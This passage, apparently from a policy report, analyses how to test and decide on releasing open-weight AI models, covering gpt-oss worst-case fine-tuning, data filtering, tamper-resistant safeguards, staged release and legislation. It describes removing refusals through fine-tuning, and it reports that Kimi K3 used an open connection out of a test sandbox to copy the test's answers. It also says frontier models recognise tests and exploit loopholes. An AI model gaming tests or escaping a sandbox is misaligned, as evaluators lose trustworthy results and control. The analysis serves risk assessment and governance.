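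## Testing what a release would add to the danger

The lag indicates roughly when a dangerous skill will become downloadable. Before a developer publishes a particular model, someone also has to find out how much it would help an attacker who can already use everything else on the market. A sound test has five steps:

1. Name the harm and the person who might cause it.
2. Measure the model as the developer intends to release it.
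3. Measure it again in the worst case, after experts have tampered with it.
4. Compare both results with what the same person could do without the model.
5. Report how uncertain the answer is.

### Naming the harm and the attacker

"Cyberattack" is too broad a harm to test, because a teenager, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service need different kinds of help. Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users who rely on tools others have published, skilled developers with a single server, professional engineering teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer.

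Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticises testers for often leaving the attacker undefined. The paper proposes describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Testers would write this description before the test, as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial, so that they could not choose an attacker afterwards to suit the results.

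The result can depend on whom the test considers. A trial in which beginners attempt a laboratory task with a model's help measures how much the model helps beginners, but provides little evidence of how much it would help a government weapons programme. Zhang notes that, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

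Beginners can download a model that an expert has already altered, so a tester who worries mainly about beginners still has to assume that an expert will alter the model.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) assesses the marginal risk of open models by comparing them with closed models and with older tools such as web search. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is easy to find online.

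Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk without open models and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied it to seven earlier studies of dangers such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies had not shown that open models increased the danger, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

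Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one automated service had produced more than 100,000. But open image models let people without any skill make images of a particular person on a laptop or phone, with no provider to refuse the request. They cite several incidents with real victims. This is one of the clearest documented harms from open weights, because closed image services offer a direct comparison.

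The judgment about software flaws is out of date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had used an open model to find flaws automatically, and they assumed better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models can now write working exploits, so an analyst has to repeat the assessment.

### Small steps that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose experts agree that a score of 60 on some test would be dangerous, and the best open model scores 40. Every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most three points more than the best open model. After seven releases, the best open model could score 61 without any developer breaking the rule. If a new model appears every six weeks, this would take about ten months.

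Kapoor and colleagues' framework partly avoids this problem because its second step is to assess the risk that would exist without any open models. An analyst overlooks the small increases only when comparing each model with the latest open one. Also comparing each model with the best one available on a fixed date, say two years earlier, would show the accumulated increase.

Defences can improve too, so the danger line need not stay at 60. Tse and colleagues therefore set their threshold at the point where the danger exceeds what society can absorb. This is reasonable if someone measures whether the defences have improved, because a developer that only assumes they have can justify any release.

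A developer may also argue that holding back a model achieves nothing when a rival is about to publish an equally good one. This is a strong argument for releasing the tenth-best open model, but a weak one for releasing the best, because its closest rival may be months behind. The argument also lets every developer use the others as an excuse to release.

Marginal risk is therefore useful for judging whether a single release matters, but it should be used with an absolute limit. OpenAI's researchers reached the same conclusion in the most detailed published test of this kind.

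### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber security (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI did not publish the altered models.

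The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser.

Results on one set of long questions about biological threats show why testers need the third step. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the ordinary version would not have shown how well the model could answer the questions.

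The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also compared it with o3, a closed model the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

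The extra training achieved little in cyber security. The researchers trained the model on 264 exercises in which a player has to break into a deliberately flawed program, then tested it on professional-level exercises it had not seen. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Several other methods added no more than four points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker studying published code in private could make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

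OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where every model scored zero unless it received hints. A test that every model fails shows that they lack some skill, but it cannot show whether one is more dangerous than another.

Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with cyber security. The model gave up early, misjudged time limits and used its tools badly. Later models are much better at long tasks, so the weak effect of cyber training on gpt-oss doesn't mean the effect on them would also be weak.

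### What OpenAI's comparison supports

On absolute risk, OpenAI argued that the altered model was at most about as capable as o3, which was below the High level. On marginal risk, it argued that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The company concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish.

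The comparison between gpt-oss and the Chinese models was uneven because OpenAI gave the additional training to gpt-oss but not to DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. This made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little danger. It also means OpenAI's results underestimate what someone could already have done with the Chinese models.

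A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI tried hard enough. Wallace and colleagues list several things they did not do that might have raised the scores, including feeding the model documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data and using software that divides a long attack among several copies of the model. The researchers used the company's best training methods, so it is hard to call the attempt weak, but the result is only a lower limit on what a determined team could achieve. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger making the general point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

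In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI compared its model with a "moving target", used its own standards and had no outside oversight. SecureBio's tests were a partial outside check, though OpenAI still decided what the results meant. Petropoulos and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Outsiders can see the flaws in OpenAI's analysis because the company published it, and in that respect OpenAI did better than these two competitors.

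### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can try to improve the worst-case result by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Further training can easily remove a model's refusals, but teaching the model something it never learned takes more work.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. They then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this attack substantially, and far better than models given safeguards after training. They also showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

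The attack was large for an experiment of this kind but cheap in absolute terms. Using the earlier rule of six operations per weight and token, it took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

which one modern data-centre chip can perform in less than a day. The main obstacle for an attacker would be collecting the text. The experiment therefore shows that filtering defeats careless or poorly informed tampering, but it leaves open how a filtered model would fare against a well-funded team with its own data. The models were also tiny compared with K3.

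Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous material that appeared in its prompt or came from a search tool. This is a serious limit, because Wallace and colleagues traced most of their altered biology model's improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. Filtering may therefore protect much less against someone who already has the right documents than against someone who does not know what to look for.

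Other studies found smaller effects from filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved the amount of some biological material. It found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving. This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because half the material is still plenty for a model to learn from, and the two models differed in other ways.

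It is less clear that filtering works for cyber security, because a model that understands programs well enough to repair them has learned much of what it needs to attack them. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all reduced the offensive abilities of recent models. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material that teaches these abilities strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". The reduction protects the public only if it survives attempts to restore the lost abilities, so the developers also need to publish tests of whether it does.

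### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Researchers have also tried to train models so that removing a safeguard takes nearly as much effort as training the model again. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed such a method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of further training.

In December 2024 Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat some defences of this kind that had looked strong. The developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, and may settle on ones it happens to resist. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little unless it comes with the number, variety and cost of the attacks tried, and unless people who want the defence to fail have also tried to break it.

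"Unlearning" methods, which are meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, have done badly by this standard. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that these methods tend to hide the knowledge without removing it. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid some of the best methods. Newer methods are meant to confine a dangerous skill to a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at a small scale.

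A developer of a large model should assume that the safeguards will fail, and the danger if they fail grows with the model's size. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and tested knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber security. The "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, was wider in larger models.

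This is expected, since a small model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal even without safeguards. But it means that two models with the same refusal rate can pose very different risks. Tse and colleagues suggest estimating the gap before training, when the developer can still choose a smaller model or spend more on filtering the data.

### Kimi K3 and the five steps

The results that AISI and CAISI published for K3 in July can fill in most of the five steps for one harm, the takeover of a company's network:

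| Step | Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Takeover of a small, weakly defended network by someone who already has a way in |
| As released | 17 of 32 steps on average, with one complete attack in ten attempts |
| Worst case | None reported |
| Best open model before K3 | GLM-5.2, with 11 steps on average |
| Best closed models | 28.5 steps on average, with safeguards switched off |
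| Main uncertainties | Only ten attempts, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms |

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks, so training it to stop refusing probably would not have changed these results much. Training it to attack better might have changed them more, but UK AISI and CAISI do not report trying this. The way K3 was hosted also limited the evaluators to a small selection of tests. An outside team can do the third step properly only if the developer agrees to provide the weights before publishing them.

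K3 clearly added to what people could download, compared with GLM-5.2. Whether it added to the danger from closed models is harder to judge. Four closed models on public sale had already completed the attack, but the institutes had switched off the safeguards that customers of the American models face. A criminal who buys access to one of those models has to get past its filters without losing the account, which is not a problem for someone using K3. K3 should be compared with what a criminal could get from the closed services in practice, and the institutes did not measure that.

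The answer also has a date. Once Z.ai had published the stronger GLM-5.3, another model at K3's level would have added much less.

### Tests that the model can see through

A test can also understate how well a model would perform in real use, if the model recognises the test and behaves more cautiously, or overstate it, if the model finds the answers. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

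In August 2026, the American security firm Frontier Security described a test in which K3 found the answers. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Frontier was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from the outside world. A mistake in the settings had left the internet connection open. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, copied the test's answers and read the solution.

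Frontier built the sandbox with AISI's software and ran the test itself, although the Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the sandbox as the British government's. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) reports a dispute over how much to blame the settings or the model's lack of guardrails.

K3 attacked nobody, unlike the American models that had recently broken out of test environments and hacked real companies. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, nonetheless argued that K3 was more worrying because it was public and lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model". The incident shows that K3 will take an available shortcut, but it is poor evidence that K3 is good at hacking, because following an open connection to a public website takes little skill. The attacks that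 K3 carried out for UK AISI and CAISI are much better evidence of its ability and willingness to attack.

The incident matters more for testers, because one who had looked only at the final answer would have credited K3 with a skill it had not used. Frontier recommends blocking all network access by default, allowing only the connections a task needs, and checking what the model did. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution with gpt-oss, blocking websites that contained solutions to its exercises, and saw no cheating through the browser.

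### Attacks with DeepSeek's models

Real attacks avoid the artificiality of laboratory tests, but they seldom include a comparison. The largest documented case began on 17 October 2026, when a China-linked hacking group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda started using a program named ARTEX. Over 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

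ARTEX connects to a separate AI model and divides the work among several agents that share what they learn. Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek, along with another commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person chose the targets and gave further instructions in Chinese at important points.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), relaying an interview in the trade publication CyberScoop, gives about 140 compromised targets, including some for which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX sometimes exceeded 1,500. Many of those commands may have been useless, so the attackers did not necessarily work almost forty times as fast.

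The attackers used familiar methods. Against one Greek government body, they used keys that it had probably never replaced, taken from a 2022 copy of its mail directory. But the AI probably lets one operator try more techniques on more targets than would be feasible by hand, according to a CrowdStrike assessment quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

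This is good evidence that AI helps attackers and much weaker evidence that open weights do. CrowdStrike's published findings do not establish whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's model or paid for access to it as a service. If it used DeepSeek's own service, the attack could have happened without an open release, and DeepSeek could in principle have noticed it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the group might have been able to carry out the attack with a closed model.

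The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, although the groups may have had other reasons to attack more. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few barriers to misuse, while Western models take much more effort to bypass. If he is right, DeepSeek adds to the danger by saving hackers that effort.

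That effort does not stop everyone. Researchers also found that a company that sells hacking software had used ChatGPT to help decrypt stolen messages, and that a group had used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. Treating closed models as perfectly guarded in a comparison would therefore exaggerate the danger open models add.

The ARTEX attacks also expose a gap in the gpt-oss tests. Wallace and colleagues used simple software around their model and warned that a system with several cooperating agents might do better. A little over a year later, attackers were using such a system, ARTEX, which its developer had published. The developer withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. A test that leaves out freely available attack software therefore no longer measures the worst case.

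The test should also include running costs. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which is stronger than the models hackers use but which TeamT5's researchers believe is too expensive for hackers to run. In the near term, a weaker model that is cheap to run may add more attacks than a frontier model does. A test of K3's abilities alone would miss this, as well as the increase in danger when cheaper chips or a smaller derivative lower the cost.

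## Deciding whether and how to release

Once testing is finished, a developer has options besides publishing the weights or keeping them private. Tse and colleagues argue that the useful question is often how to release a model rather than whether to release it.

### The options between closed and open

| What the developer does | Benefits it keeps | Control it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Lets vetted testers use the model on its own servers | Outside checks, early help for defenders | Nearly all |
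| Sells access through an API | Wide use | Filters, records and the power to close accounts |
| Lets approved users download the weights | Deep research, private use | None over a copy that leaks |
| Publishes a weaker version | All the benefits of openness, with a less able model | Control of the stronger version only |
| Delays publication | All of them, but later | Nearly all until publication, then none |
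| Publishes everything at once | All of them | Only the licence |

A developer can combine these options, for example by letting vetted testers use the model first, then selling access, and publishing the weights months later. It has to follow that order because it cannot restrict access again once the weights are public.

Each option has a weakness. Worst-case testing requires the weights, so testers who can only prompt the model cannot do it. Customers with paid access may remove the model's safeguards if they can fine-tune it. Controlled download depends on every approved user keeping the files safe, and Meta's first Llama model, released this way, leaked within about a week. A developer can put a hidden mark in the weights to help identify leaked copies, but a determined user can remove it. Researchers are working on encrypted weights that would run only after a chip received an authorised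 key, but nobody has demonstrated this with a frontier model.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed guide to this decision is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published in November 2026. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for more precautions. To decide where these lines should be for an open model, a developer considers four dimensions:

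- The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including which laws apply and whether anyone supervises its use.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or a fault in the model.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do to make the harm possible.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

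The environment, the threat and the capability determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb, so whether a given model is acceptable to release could depend on how good hospitals' network security is that year. But published weights reach every country at once, and a developer cannot limit them to the well-prepared ones.

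Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together and give no formula. Still, some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why they set lower capability thresholds for open models. Suppose that 100 criminals a year would try to use a closed model to break into a company's network, and the provider's filters and account bans would stop 75 of them. If the developer published the weights, nobody would stop any of them, and another 50 who avoid closed services would join in. Each criminal makes one attempt, and companies can cope with 15 extra break-ins a year. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the thresholds are:

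closed: 25 × s = 15, so s = 60%

open: 150 × s = 15, so s = 10%.

The developer could therefore sell access to a model that succeeds in up to 60% of attempts, but could publish one only if it succeeds in 10% or fewer.

The framework also calls for worst-case testing of open models. These tests already account for attackers altering the model, so a developer that runs them should not lower the threshold again for that reason. The lost controls and the additional attackers are still good reasons for a lower threshold.

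Openness can also raise the threshold by making society more resilient, because defenders who have the weights can build their own protections and respond faster. Tse and colleagues think this argument holds only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risks are broadly acceptable even after others modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights, with documentation and a way for people to report harm. In the yellow zone, the risks are tolerable only if the developer and the hosts take precautions, so the release should be restricted or staged. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

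Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because a closed provider can rely on filters and identity checks that cannot be enforced once the weights are published. Releasing the model in stages does not by itself make the last stage safer. The developer should publish a yellow-zone model's weights only after something, such as a lasting change to the model or better defences, has moved it into the green zone. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others defend themselves and ask hosts to remove it.

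### An invented model in the zones

Suppose a developer has just finished a model called Heron. Before testing it, the developer describes the attacker using the six attributes Zhang proposes. The attacker is a gang of five people with ordinary programming skills, some knowledge of company networks, one rented server, $50,000 and three months. The developer also has its own experts alter the model, since the gang could download an altered copy.

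The developer uses the numbers of attackers from the earlier example. It rates up to 15 expected break-ins a year as green, up to 50 as yellow and more than 50 as red.

| How people get Heron | Success rate | Expected break-ins a year | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an API | 14% at most | 3.5 | Green |
| As published weights, unaltered | 4% | 6 | Green |
| As published weights, altered by experts | 14% | 21 | Yellow |
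| The same, after three months of repairs | 9% | 13.5 | Green |

The developer sells access to Heron through an API and lets vetted security firms use the model to find weaknesses in common software. If it had tested only the unaltered model, it would have published the weights immediately. Companies repair the flaws that Heron exploited most often, and in a new test the altered model succeeds in only 9% of attempts. The developer can now publish the weights, as long as Heron has not crossed a red line in another area such as biology.

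However, this result depends on how many criminals would use Heron, which no test of the model can measure. With 200 attackers instead of 150, the last row would show 18 break-ins and Heron would still be yellow.

### Who has to prove what

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also propose tiers of openness in *Beyond the Binary*. They want developers to open advanced models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", but they would not apply this condition to every open model. Some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open models would make little sense.

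The two schemes differ most on who should decide. Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Özcan and colleagues consider this a central problem, since a model that one company thinks too dangerous to release openly can be "freely published by another with minimal evaluation". They want safety institutes and other outside experts to help set common standards. Their criticism is persuasive because the public bears the risk of the most permissive company's decision.

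But their demand for demonstrated safety is hard to meet. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that it may soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out the next level of dangerous capability with current methods. If that happens, the demand, taken literally, would prevent anyone from publishing a strong model.

A developer could more realistically show what a particular attacker can and cannot do with the model, which is the purpose of Zhang's profiles. They don't settle whether to release the model, and Zhang leaves staged release and acceptable levels of risk for later work. A profile can help establish that a gang of five would succeed with Heron in 14% of attempts, but someone still has to decide whether 21 break-ins a year are too many.

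### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 combined several of these options. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its API, and published the weights last.

The best-supported date for the release of GLM-5.3's weights is 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the release the previous evening, and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the same date. NIST, the US government's standards agency, says that the weights came two weeks after Z.ai announced the model. Z.ai's own model card has no date. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, based on a visit to Hugging Face on 2 September. Z.ai may have created the Hugging Face page a few days before opening it to the public, which would explain the earlier date.

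The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber ability developed "faster than we expected". Axios reports Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks so that it would learn to find vulnerabilities. Both can be true if the company wanted an improvement and got a larger one than it planned for.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai reports that this training raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, the number of tasks solved under the shorter time limit rose from 29 to 105 out of 869. People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had the base for a much more dangerous model, although they would have needed Z.ai's skill, data and computing power to make it. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have revealed this only if it included training as good as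 Z.ai's. Outside testing of GLM-5.2 also came late, as CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights.

Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. The warnings probably did more lasting good than the work on the model's safety controls, because an attacker can remove the controls but cannot undo a repair. However, organisations had only two weeks to repair their systems, and the warnings covered only known flaws.

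The published model was still good at writing exploits. In Anthropic's 100-task test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, so the two companies made opposite decisions about models of fairly similar ability on this task. However, Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models in April, while several closed models were better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits by August.

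*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A developer cannot adopt that policy for a model after publishing its weights. By 2 September, five days after publication, people had downloaded one set of compressed copies of GLM-5.3 more than 74,000 times, according to noze.

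Z.ai's licence keeps one control. A company that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if its group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. noze points out that Z.ai decides what the review covers. The review could make a large cloud firm watch for misuse, which would affect many users. But it does not apply to smaller hosts or to criminals who run the model themselves, and large cloud firms are probably already the hosts best able to detect misuse. The clause may strengthen Z.ai's bargaining position more than it improves security.

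Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion weights compared with the full model's 753 billion and no such clause in its licence. By 2 September it had 441,000 downloads, while the full model had 94,000. Download counts are a rough guide, but they suggest that many users are content with a weaker version. A developer could therefore meet much of the demand for open weights by releasing a smaller model and keeping its strongest one closed.

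### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent instead weakened the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That month, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber and biological abilities would reach a level where "it's actually possible to do harm".

This approach could preserve most of the benefits of openness, since a hospital or a translator has no use for a model that writes exploits. Network defenders lose more, because they use some of the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. Ding and Anderson say the recent models are better at defence. But a developer should not use such a reduction to move a model from yellow to green until worst-case testing has shown that the reduction lasts.

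Moonshot has avoided increasing the danger but has not reduced it, because an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro unhelpful can still use K3 or GLM-5.3.

The companies may have acted partly because of Beijing's draft export controls. If so, the reductions are weak evidence that voluntary schemes work, because the companies could expect legal trouble if they did nothing.

### How release decisions go wrong

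The framework's largest gap is that it gives no test score at which a model moves from one zone to another. Two honest reviewers could therefore put GLM-5.3 in different zones, and a dishonest one could choose the zone after seeing the results. Although Heron's numbers are partly guesses, they are better than none, because an outsider can challenge the estimate of 150 attackers but nobody can check a judgment that the risk is "broadly acceptable".

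A rival's release is a good reason to publish a model only if people can already download the rival's model and someone has tested it in the same way as the new one. A prediction that a rival will soon publish is closer to an excuse. Suppose the best open model already available succeeds in 12% of attempts after experts have altered it. The same 150 criminals could then cause 18 break-ins a year without Heron, so publishing Heron would add only three.

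Standards can also drift from one version to the next. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, post-training, design, tools or release method. GLM-5.3 had the same base model as its predecessor but twice the ExploitBench score, so a developer that relied on the old assessment would have missed the increase.

But another part of the framework makes drift more likely. It recommends the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for models that exceed the closed frontier, and simplified testing for models well below it. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes. In a year or two, a new model of the same ability might qualify for simplified testing only because closed models had improved. It would be just as capable of attacking a hospital whose defences had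 not improved. Tse and colleagues tell developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but requiring full testing above a fixed level of ability would be a more reliable safeguard.

The company that judges the risk of a release usually also earns money from it. Z.ai helped write the framework, which cites the company's GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access. The model's cyber ability was the justification for the delay, but the model card also advertises it as one of the main improvements.

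Z.ai had also announced the two-week delay before the safety evaluation was complete. If the evaluation had gone badly, the company would have had to break a public promise while competing with Kimi K3. A developer can reduce this pressure by waiting to set a publication date until the evaluation is complete and outside auditors have had the weights and enough time to test them.

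## Writing rules for developers and hosts at home

Z.ai set its own safety standard for GLM-5.3 and judged for itself whether the model met it. A legislature can take part of that decision away from domestic developers. It also has some power over foreign developers that do business in the country and over the hosts that store or run their models.

### The choices for a legislator

| Rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
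|---|---|---|
| No special rule | A crime or injury that existing law covers | Police, prosecutors and courts |
| Transparency duties | Training compute or revenue above a threshold | A regulator or attorney general |
| Mandatory testing | Compute or ability above a threshold, before release | A safety institute or licensed auditors, backed by a regulator |
| Licence to publish | The same, but an official must also approve | A licensing agency |
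| Liability | Harm that the developer could have prevented | Injured people, through the courts |
| Duties on hosts | An upload, or an official finding that a model is dangerous | A regulator of platforms and cloud firms |

Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever software the criminal uses. Leaving the law as it is places no new burden on honest developers, and this approach suits models whose marginal risk is low. But prosecutors act after the harm, when nobody can take the weights back, and many attackers live in countries that won't extradite them.

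Transparency duties require a developer to publish its safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents. They cost a large company little and give legislators facts they can use to write stricter rules. However, a developer can accurately describe a model's danger, publish the model anyway, and still comply fully.

Mandatory testing produces these facts early enough to change the outcome, but it achieves little unless the law also forbids releasing a model that fails. Small developers would find the tests hardest to afford. OpenAI called for mandatory testing in June 2026, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such a requirement would favour large companies and could shut DeepSeek and Qwen out of the American market.

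A licensing requirement lets officials stop a model whose danger no standard test covers. Officials can also delay a release for political reasons or refuse too many models, since the public will blame them for a disaster but not for a useful model that was never released. A 2025 Senate bill came close to requiring a licence. According to Biometric Update, it would have barred developers from deploying the largest models, including through open-source release, unless they gave government evaluators the code, data and weights the evaluators asked for.

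Liability rules let the developer decide whether to release a model but make the developer pay for the harm it causes, so no regulator has to predict that harm. They work badly for open models because a victim may have to prove that an attacker used a particular model, perhaps one that an anonymous person had altered. A start-up also can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters Google. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, cover software but exempt free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially.

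### Duties on hosts

Most people get models from a few large platforms and cloud firms, and a national law can reach many of these even when the developer is abroad. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes forbidding hosts to offer a model that has failed a safety assessment. He answers the objection that criminals would still find copies by pointing out that governments ban guns and child abuse images despite the same problem. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would not use it. This argument is convincing for ordinary companies but less so for organised hackers, who need only one copy.

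Rules could require a platform that stores files to identify whoever uploads a very capable model, ask for test results, and delete the model if a regulator orders it. Finding copies of the model is harder. A host can recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. To remove one Qwen model completely, Hugging Face would also have to work out which of the many Qwen derivatives came from it, relying mostly on the uploaders' own labels.

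A cloud firm that runs a model can do more because it handles the requests. The law could require it to use the same controls as the provider of a closed model. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have put frontier models, chips and rented computing under a single AI Safety Review Office.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that ignores a clear notice can lose its protection from liability. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users upload, but it might not protect a cloud firm that runs a model and so helps produce harmful answers.

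Broad duties on hosts would push developers and users towards foreign platforms or file-sharing networks. Developers and users would have less reason to leave if hosts had to act only on a short list of models that have failed a published test than if they had to screen every model on Hugging Face.

### The EU's AI Act

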